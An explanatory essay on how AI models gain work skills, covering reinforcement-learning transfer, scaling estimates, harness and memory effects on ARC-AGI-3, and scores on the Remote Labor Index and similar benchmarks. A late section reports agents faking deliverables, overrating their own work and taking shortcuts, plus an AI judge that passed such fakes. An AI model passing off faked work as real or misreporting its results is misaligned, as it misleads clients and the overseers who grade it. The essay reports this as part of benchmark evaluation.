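Expert systems were programs that applied rules written by people. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suspect this bacterium". MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics. XCON, which the computer maker DEC began using in 1980, checked that the parts in a customer's order would fit together. Companies invested heavily in expert systems during the 1980s, then lost interest when many proved expensive to maintain and couldn't handle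 cases their rules didn't cover.

Millidge's comparison fits the economics fairly well, because in both cases someone pays experts to cover one field at a time and has to pay again when the field changes. It fits the technology less well. An expert who writes a practice task specifies what a good result looks like, and the model has to find a way to produce it, which may be one the expert couldn't have described. The training also builds on a model that can already read an untidy email, whereas XCON couldn't process an order that its rules didn't cover.

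People who are more optimistic about this practice can accept that it is laborious. A laboratory can find a valuable skill that its models lack, build practice tasks for it, include them in the next training run, and repeat the process for another skill. Every copy of the new model then has the added skill. This could automate a large part of office work even if models never learned the way people do.

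XCON is some evidence that a system can be valuable without general intelligence. DEC estimated that it saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. But XCON did one task that DEC repeated for a great many orders. An expert system for a rarer task would have cost about as much to build and saved less. Nor did the rules about infections in MYCIN, another expert system, make the next system any cheaper to build. Training models on one skill after another is a better business than expert systems were if practice on one task also helps with the next.

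### Does practice carry over?

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models in one of five simple environments, such as a shopping website or a simulated household, and then tested them in the other four. Scores rose by between 15 and 79 points in the environment a model was trained in, but by an average of only about 3.4 points in the others. Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. One model's shopping score fell from 29 to 10 after it was trained in a grid world.

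Two other experiments showed similar limits. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised scores with unfamiliar tools by about one point, and a better method raised them two to four times as much. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), models improved as much on new problems of a similar kind as on the kinds they had practised, but less than half as much when the structure of the decisions changed.

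The most encouraging result comes from Mehta and colleagues' second study, in which they trained a much larger model on 363 long office tasks, none of them in software engineering. After training, the model passed 11 of 40 unseen office tasks, up from 4. Its scores on two software engineering benchmarks also rose, from 20.5 to 26.3 percent and from 44.9 to 47.7 percent. The model showed better working habits too. On one of the software benchmarks, it ran a formal test in 73 percent of its attempts, up from 37.5 percent, and added about a quarter as much code as before.

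One reason for caution is that Mehta and colleagues did a single training run. They also work for Surge AI, which sells training environments and benefits from the finding that practice carries over. Before any reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6. It may have learned its good habits from Kimi, and the study wasn't designed to separate the effects of the two stages.

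Other training on agent tasks has brought gains of a similar size on outside tests. The model that practised in the simulated parts shop improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three of them, and *Rufus-Air* reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two. Like the training, these tests involve using tools or serving customers, so they are closer to what the models practised than programming is to office work.

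In experiments on shorter problems, training on one skill sometimes improved other skills and sometimes made them worse. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at games improved algebra by 21.8 percent. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics practice helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding, whereas Yin and colleagues' model got much better at coding after practising mathematics. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), mathematics training slightly lowered scores in other fields throughout, and the gap between mathematics and those fields widened as training went on. The starting model probably matters a lot, since *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that the effects of coding practice on other skills depended on whether the model had already learned to follow instructions.

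So some skill carries over between tasks, which never happened with MYCIN's rules, but so little that laboratories still have to buy practice tasks for each new kind of work. All of these experiments used open models, and the largest developers don't publish which tasks they train theirs on. Their models might generalise better because they were trained on a far wider range of tasks, but nobody outside those companies can check.

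### Ord's million-fold estimate

If practice doesn't spread far by itself, a developer might hope to make the model better at everything with an enormous amount of it. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that this would be hopelessly expensive. He estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more computing power for reinforcement learning. He put this together from published charts:

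1. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, went from about 20 to 80 percent on a mathematics exam when it used 100 times more computing power to think about its answers.
2. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it went only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 would take 10,000 times more. A later chart, which also covered its successor o3, roughly confirmed this.
3. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computing power for pre-training, the initial stage of learning to predict text. According to two earlier estimates, a model would need about 1,000 times more thinking to get the same benefit.
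4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, so 1,000 (10³) becomes 1,000,000 (10⁶).

Ord argues that reinforcement learning has still been good value because developers started with so little of it. If it costs 1 percent as much as pre-training, using ten times more raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pre-training. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025.

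The estimate is very rough. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, the slopes come mainly from one kind of mathematics exam, and the third step uses an exchange rate from other work. Ord calls the comparison with GPT generations "an educated guess". It also assumes that the method stays the same.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published in the same month, studied how the returns change with more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted this curve:

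R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after training with computing power C, R₀ is its starting share, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. A curve fitted to the first half of a very long training run predicted the second half well. Two months later, Patel complained that reinforcement learning had no well-fitted public trend. The curve partly answers that complaint, but it only describes problems like those in training, which were mostly in mathematics.

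The ceiling can be raised, although it sounds even worse than Ord's estimate because beyond some point more computing power adds almost nothing. It moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the method or used a larger model, and just calculating the network's last step more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise found that larger models learn more efficiently, though this advantage levels off. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is sceptical of another hope, that past training environments were so poor that good ones would bring a sudden jump.

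None of this work tests the million-fold figure. Models have kept improving quickly, as results on FrontierMath's hardest problems show, but developers don't say how much of that came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger models, better data or more thinking time. Ord's argument is also about raising general ability, and a laboratory that wants to add one skill needs far less, as Xi and colleagues showed by raising a small model's shopping score from 15 to 88.

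### When a skill pays for itself

Whether it makes sense to train a particular skill depends mostly on how many people do the task. Training pays off when

n × s × t > F

where n is the number of workers who do the task, s is the yearly saving per worker after the cost of running and checking the AI, t is the number of years for which the skill stays useful, and F is the fixed cost of training it.

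Barber and Denain's prices allow a rough guess at F. A detailed copy of a complex program costs about $300,000. Practice tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and 500 of them at $1,000 each would cost $500,000. Computing power for training costs about $2,400 per task by one estimate, which adds $1.2 million and brings the total to $2 million. The number of practice tasks is illustrative, as are the table's numbers of workers, its savings, and the lower fixed cost in its last column.

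| Task | Workers | Yearly saving per worker | Total yearly saving | Time to recover $2 million | Time to recover $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling invoices | 200,000 | $500 | $100 million | 1 week | 2 hours |
| Checking one type of insurance claim | 2,000 | $1,000 | $2 million | 1 year | 4 days |
| Spotting macrophages on one laboratory's slides | 3 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 133 years | 16 months |

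The table counts the whole saving. If the developer can charge only a tenth of it, recovering the cost takes ten times as long, which is still within three months for the invoices but ten years for the insurance claims. Upkeep makes rare tasks look even worse, since a new version of the software may require rebuilding part of the environment.

This is why Patel's macrophage example supports his argument well but is weak evidence about invoices. At today's prices, a developer would train models on the common skills and leave the local ones to people, or to models that can learn them from instructions.

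A lower fixed cost would make more skills worth training. *ToolVerse* (2026) describes a way to turn descriptions of software tools into working practice environments automatically, and the tasks in *Rufus-Air* came from 1,000 synthetic environments. But in the example above, free environments and tasks would save only $800,000 of the $2 million, because the rest is for computing power. The computing cost can also fall when the model is small and the tasks are short. Each of Yin and colleagues' main training runs took 20 to 27 hours of processor time, which would cost up to about $80 at an illustrative $3 an hour, though long office tasks need far more processor time.

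Someone still has to know how to train the model. According to AI Engineer, the start-up Prime Intellect wants specialists to be able to adapt an open model to their own tasks, but the details remain difficult. The fixed cost also includes the biologist's time labelling slides. Even at $20,000, her laboratory would lose money if, within 16 months, it changed how it prepares slides.

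## What tools, memory and surrounding software add

A developer can also get more from a model without retraining it by improving its harness, the software around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that the computing power behind leading models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each roughly tripling every year. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", or removing handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. He expected the three together to bring another jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

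Aschenbrenner mainly had three handicaps in mind: models couldn't take in enough background to settle into a job, had little time to think, and couldn't use a computer. Developers have since worked on all three. But he gave yearly rates only for computing power and algorithms, not for unhobbling, so his essay doesn't show how much unhobbling adds. The term covers changes to the model as well as to the software around it. OpenAI, for example, got its models to think for longer mainly by training them to do so.

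### What each part does

Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. On each turn, the model gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves, but no rules or stated goal. To score 100 percent, it must finish every level in no more moves than the median person who finished that level on a first attempt, so the score depends on efficiency as well as on games solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48 percent on the public games.

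The most basic part of a harness is access to tools. Without them, a model has to do everything in words, including work that a short program can do exactly, such as finding the shortest way through a maze. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first milestone prize in its open competition to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model from September 2026, also wrote programs when it could run code. For one maze game, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle fights, predict moving patrols and compare its predictions with what happened, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

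In computer use, the harness sends the model screenshots and carries out the clicks and keystrokes the model outputs. This lets a model work with the many office programs that can be operated only through their on-screen interface. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, beat a daily challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2* this way, although the game came out after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra the world's best computer use model, a claim from the company that sells it. It's hard to say how many points computer use adds, because a model without it scores zero on tasks in programs that have no other interface.

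Notes save an agent from having to work everything out again each session. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes a test in which a small Gemini model scored 37.3 percent without notes and 96.4 percent with notes made by GPT-5.6. With the notes, it also wrote a third as much text per game. But the notes came from the same games, so they worked like a walkthrough, and Agno was testing its own product. In Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, another run by the small model with GPT-5.6's notes scored 88.8 percent, while a DeepSeek model with notes from GPT-5.6 had reached only 50.1 percent when its run stopped. Such notes are valuable in an office where the same job recurs. Asawa and colleagues found that notes can also hinder an agent.

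Retrieval supplies facts that the model never saw in training, such as a company's refund policy. The software searches the company's documents for passages close in meaning to the request and copies the best matches into the context. Retrieval also lets an agent search its own history when the history is too long to read. A harness from Duke University let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to look up the earlier moves it needed. With the harness, the model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent in one game but stayed at 0 in another. The researchers had designed the harness around three public games, and it helped with only some of the others.

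A reviewer can catch an early guess before the agent starts treating it as a fact. Karten's *Continual Harness* has the agent rate each of its notes from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed), and runs a refining step after every lost game and finished level. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes the model write a game's rules as a program, then tests the program against what has happened so far. Office work seldom allows such an exact test, so the reviewer is usually a second model that reads the result. Researchers tried this kind of reviewer loop on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects.

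More running time lets a model work through a problem before it acts. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate with the investor Michael Burry and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Patel said that if most of the past year's gains came from longer thinking, sustaining them would require an exponential increase in the cost of running the models.

### One model in two harnesses

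In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done original mathematics, did so poorly at simple puzzle games. The model scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could still see its past moves and some brief comments, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

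OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes the model's earlier work when the conversation gets too long. The score rose to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had previously examined the reasoning of two earlier models to find out how they failed. OpenAI's result suggests that some of what looks like poor reasoning in such records is due to lost memory.

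When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on unreleased games in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning and using compaction. Both harnesses allowed longer or shorter reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
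|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The figures most people quote, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different effort levels. With effort held at the maximum, the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 points. It adds far more at lower effort levels, so no single number describes its contribution. Small differences in the table don't mean much, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. That may also be why Astra did worse with low effort than with none.

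Memory made up for most of the missing reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. Within the Standard harness, the run with the most reasoning cost about half as much as the run with none, probably because a model that reasons first wastes fewer moves. So longer reasoning doesn't always raise the total cost, although Patel's warning might suggest that it does.

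ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models because that setup gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI objects that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests them under conditions in which nobody uses them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two sides also disagreed about whether the official test connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

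The Standard harness is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter score should matter more to an employer, who buys a model together with its memory features. Comparing one model's Provider Adapter score with another's Standard score is a mistake. TNW admits that its launch coverage did this when it compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent.

Companies that build harnesses claim even larger gains for older models. Zeng and colleagues report 95.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, where the official harness got 13.3. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2, but doesn't establish that the two scores come from the same games. These are the builders' own figures, and Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went badly and kept the better score. The creators of ARC-AGI-3 published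 a harness that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score can mean. Still, some of these gains are probably real, because OpenAI tripled Sol's score without telling it anything about the games.

### Changing the model instead

Better models also raised scores while the harness stayed the same. In the official harness, the best score was about 0.5 percent in March 2026. Sol reached 7.8 percent in early July, Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month, and Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

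ARC Prize's *Results* shows how much the model still matters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4 percent in late September, and its smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 percent nine days later. The table doesn't list the harness each model used, so some of that gap could come from the software. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97 percent, so the benchmark has little room left to measure further gains from better models or better software.

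The scores for Sol and Astra at maximum effort allow a rough split of the credit:

| | Official or Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (held-back games) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from Sol in the poorer harness to Astra in the better one adds 85.3 points. Changing the model first adds 49.4 points, and changing the harness then adds 35.9. In the reverse order, the harness adds 25.0 points and the model adds 60.3. The model therefore accounts for 58 to 71 percent of the gain, depending on the order, and the harness accounts for the rest.

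About 11 points can't be credited to the model or the memory features alone, because Astra gained more from those features than Sol did. The split may be unreliable because the two models played different games. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, but Sol did better on them than on the others. The split also applies only to these two models and these two memory features. With Zeng and colleagues' harness, nearly all of the gain from 13.3 percent would be credited to the software.

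Some gains can't be credited separately to the model and the harness, even in principle. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so setting the harness to keep that reasoning helps because of the training. The Standard harness gives every model the same space for notes, but Astra used its space unusually well, inventing a compact shorthand for the objects in a game, their positions and the next few moves. Successful techniques also tend to move from the harness into the model. Researchers first got models to reason step by step by asking them to in the prompt, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it without being asked.

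### Tools outside coding

Puzzle games are very different from most paid work, but in the debate with Burry and Patel, Clark argues that tools should matter there too. He calls coding relatively "closed loop" because a model can write code, run it, read the error and try again without a person passing information between the model and the outside world. In most other work, a person had to do that. Clark thinks web search and connectors have now closed much of this loop. Connectors link a model to other programs and data, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

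Clark's example is his own research into how the costs of reaching orbit and of solar power have changed. Previously, he could do this with a language model only by going back and forth between it and everything else he was using. Now the model can look things up itself. He expects what happened to programmers to happen to people in law, science, consultancy and other office work. His company sells these tools, so he has an interest in this forecast, but people who have had to paste the same table into a chatbot repeatedly will recognise the problem he describes.

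To work on its own, a model has to act and then check the result, and Clark's tools help much more with acting than with checking. In programming, a failed test shows that something is wrong. A web search returns more text, which may also be wrong. Two websites can agree on the cost of a rocket launch because one copied the other, or disagree because one gives the price charged to customers and the other the cost to the company. Clark's argument is strongest for office tasks that have a built-in check, such as matching an invoice to an order. For a legal memo or a consultant's recommendation, search removes a lot of tedious work, but someone still has to judge whether the answer is right.

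### Knowing which information matters

In the simulated parts shop, GPT-5.2 missed orders that a single search would have found. A better tool could have shown that there were more orders, so a good designer can sometimes make up for a model's poor judgment, but only by foreseeing the mistake.

The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) thinks the need for context will eventually limit what harnesses can do. A senior engineer learns about a company by reading its code, talking to colleagues and finishing projects. An AI agent could build up the same knowledge, he says, but often no faster than a person, because it has to wait for a feature to go live to learn what happens. He expects progress on long tasks to depart from its past trend once a job needs more context than a harness can supply. He also doubts that firms will necessarily let agents work in a way that builds this knowledge.

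The results in the Standard harness are some evidence that this limit isn't fixed. A model there has to decide for itself what to write down, and the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months, partly because models got better at judging what matters. But in ARC-AGI-3 the rules never change, and everything a player needs to know eventually appears on the screen. An agent that handles overdue invoices may have every contract and email and still not know that the owner, over lunch, promised one customer an extra month to pay. To find out, it would have to suspect that the records were incomplete and ask.

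## How much paid work AI systems complete in tests

The Remote Labor Index tests only whether an AI agent can deliver work that a paying client would accept. Each project comes with a client's brief and all the files needed, and a professional has already completed it once.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of their test projects from freelancers who had already completed them. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 per project for the brief, the input files and the finished result. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from elsewhere, they had 240. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, and another is to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5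 hours. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633 for the original work.

The Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, belonging to a team or waiting months for a result. It also leaves out anything that an evaluator couldn't inspect in a web browser. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that this second exclusion tilts the Index towards pictures, video and sound.

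Three people compare each AI result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where they rate the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI results become more complex.

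### From 2.5 to 41 percent

In October 2025 the best agent, the commercial product Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. The completed projects were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2 percent. Agents delivered 8-second videos when clients had asked for 8 minutes, and showed houses whose appearance changed from one view to the next. More than a sixth of the results had corrupt or empty files. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and collecting data from websites. Gemini 3 Pro later completed 1.25 percent of the projects.

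The scores have since risen quickly. The last column works out how many projects each percentage represents.

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
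| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent, which fits 35 successes out of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only those 218 when the American government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the missing projects came evenly from all fields and levels of difficulty. The score published since then, 15.8 percent, fits 38 successes out of 240, so evaluators probably graded the other 22 projects and passed three.

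The November figures come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes them from comparisons that Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5.2. In October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed about a fifth of the projects, which fits the scores for Astra and Opus 5.5. There is more reason for caution about the 41.3 percent score because the company that announced it also sells the model. With only 240 projects, chance alone could move that score by about six points either way.

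Hinchcliffe notes that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months but warns against extrapolating this trend, which would put the score above 100 percent after two more doublings.

### What changed besides the model

The 2025 agents worked under poor conditions. Brand and Burnham report that they had one hour for projects that took people days, and little of the relevant software installed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a spending limit of $30 per project.

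By July 2026, agents were tested under much better conditions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, when it needed one, a powerful graphics processor. It could spend $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. It could also operate the desktop with a mouse and keyboard. This ability had not helped in 2025, when GPT-5 completed about four projects by typing commands and two with a mouse and keyboard.

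The Center also added a "critic" agent, which opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The Center found the critic especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it doesn't report a score without the critic.

So the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects both better models and better test conditions. Two comparisons suggest that the models mattered a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and better software than the first agents but completed only 3.75 percent of projects. In July, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same harness. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center had set the limits so that few projects would reach them. Running one of the 2025 models under the July conditions would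 be a better test of how much the models mattered.

The budget also affects whether a success is worth paying for. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average price of the human work. With the same spending and a success rate of 41 percent, each acceptable result would cost about $360.

### A failed project

In one project, a client wanted to redesign a bathroom. The client supplied a scanned floor plan from the land registry, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and realistic images of the new room.

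GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image of the room, but it had made the image with an image generator. A designer would normally build the room as a 3D model and have software produce the image from it, so that the client can see what fits where. The 3D model that GPT-5.5 delivered with the image was misshapen and had no surface detail. Fable 5 produced a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but the Center says that a client wouldn't have accepted its work either.

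Fable 5 came closer on a project to redesign an engagement ring around a differently shaped stone. Its ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude.

### Why an AI judge gave scores that were too high

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center built an AI judge. This agent opens the AI's result and the professional's in the appropriate programs and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's pass mark so that it passed about 3 percent of the projects by four older models, as people had. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

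| Model | People passed | AI judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The Center thinks this happens because judging the work requires the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom image, the judge has to open the 3D file and look around the room, and agents are still bad at using 3D software. The way the Center set the pass mark probably contributed too. Older agents often handed in empty files or childish drawings, which are easy to reject. A pass mark that works for those can be far too lenient for an attractive fake.

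The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers see which of two models is better. Using it as a grader in training would be more dangerous, because a laboratory would sometimes reward faked work. Mantas Mazeika told IT Brew that his team first noticed agents taking such shortcuts on the Remote Labor Index.

### Why other tests give such different scores

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. APEX-Agents, from the data company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, the agent has to determine whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The agent gets a folder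 with the facts of the case, but also with files about another client and about privacy laws from outside Europe.

Brand and Burnham compared these two tests with the Remote Labor Index in February 2026:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI |
| Usual result | Images, video, sound, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets | A text answer |
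| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | People, who compare it with a professional's work | People, who compare it with a professional's work | An AI model with a checklist |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

On GDPval, evaluators preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the professional's on 60 percent of the tasks and rated the two equal on another 14 percent. The scores on all three tests are nine months old. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about tenfold since then, so the other two scores may well be out of date too.

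Task length explains little of the difference. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but AI systems score much lower on it than on GDPval, and on the Remote Labor Index agents did no worse on longer projects. The type of output probably matters more. AI systems have had far more success with text than with 3D models or video, and GDPval consists mostly of research and writing.

Mercor's experts made their tasks harder with the help of language models, so the 30 percent figure may understate how often a model could do an ordinary task at a bank. An agent on APEX-Agents also has to work out which files are relevant, while one on GDPval gets only the files it needs. The APEX-Agents harness offers 79 tools, which the model has to add and remove for itself. Brand and Burnham suspect that a plain coding agent would do better.

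In the comparisons with human work, an evaluator choosing between two reports may prefer the more polished-looking one, while a client who has to act on the report would care more about whether it is right. Brand and Burnham say little is known about how the evaluators are encouraged to think like clients.

### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham's main criticism is that the tasks in all three tests are well defined and self-contained. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. An employee can ask what the manager meant and show a draft, and may learn halfway through that the customer has changed his mind. She also has to keep the company's policies in mind while doing other work. This is a bigger problem for GDPval than for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers also work with little knowledge of the client's business.

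Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but they don't think even a perfect score would mean AI could replace whole professions. People would hand more of the execution to AI and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

Existing tests barely cover most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupations. Only 208 of the 923 occupations have a task covered by at least five test questions. The benchmarks reach 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 in the main healthcare group and 9 of the 62 in education. Mercor has a commercial interest in demand for more tests, but the gap is too large for a somewhat different counting method to close.

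### Crashing waves or a rising tide

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more occupations by using much simpler tests. The MIT researchers wanted to know whether AI progress comes as a crashing wave or a rising tide. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at a narrow group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they get somewhat better at almost everything.

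The study started from the government's list of what people do in each occupation and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. This left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, and the results so far cover 6,648 of those 11,768. GPT-5 turned each task into short written cases that contained all the necessary information. 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered the cases in at most 700 words.

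People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means the answer is barely good enough for a manager to accept without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Across more than 60,000 ratings, 60 percent of the answers got at least a 7, 49.7 percent got at least an 8, and 27 percent got a 9.

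To tell a wave from a tide, Mertens and colleagues looked at how fast success falls as tasks get longer. They fitted this curve:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀ T))

T is the time a person would need, in minutes. The curve gives a success rate of 63 percent for a one-hour task and 57 percent for a ten-hour task, so tasks that take ten times as long are only slightly harder. Data on programming and research tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, give a steeper slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27. With that slope, a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time would succeed only 34 percent of the time on tasks ten times as long. When the curve is steep, progress comes in waves, because a small improvement takes the model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at tasks of a certain length. On a flat curve, the same improvement raises success rates slightly for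 tasks of all lengths.

Mertens and colleagues compared models of different ages. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks and, with a few exceptions, in every group of occupations. If this continued, the leading models would produce at least barely acceptable answers on 88 to 97 percent of such tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because computing power and algorithms may not keep improving at the same pace.

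These success rates are much higher than those on the Remote Labor Index, where models from the same period completed at most 2.5 percent of projects. The main reason is probably that Mertens and colleagues asked only for a short piece of text. The workers said the cases would take a person 10.6 hours on average, which is long for a 700-word answer. Much of that time presumably goes to gathering information that the prompt already contained, or to work that never appears in the answer.

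Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group, at 69 percent, but these workers were rating texts about repairs rather than actual repairs. Legal work had the lowest, at 49.8 percent. Computing and mathematics had a rate of 55.6 percent, below the overall average, even though developers have put a lot of effort into training models to program.
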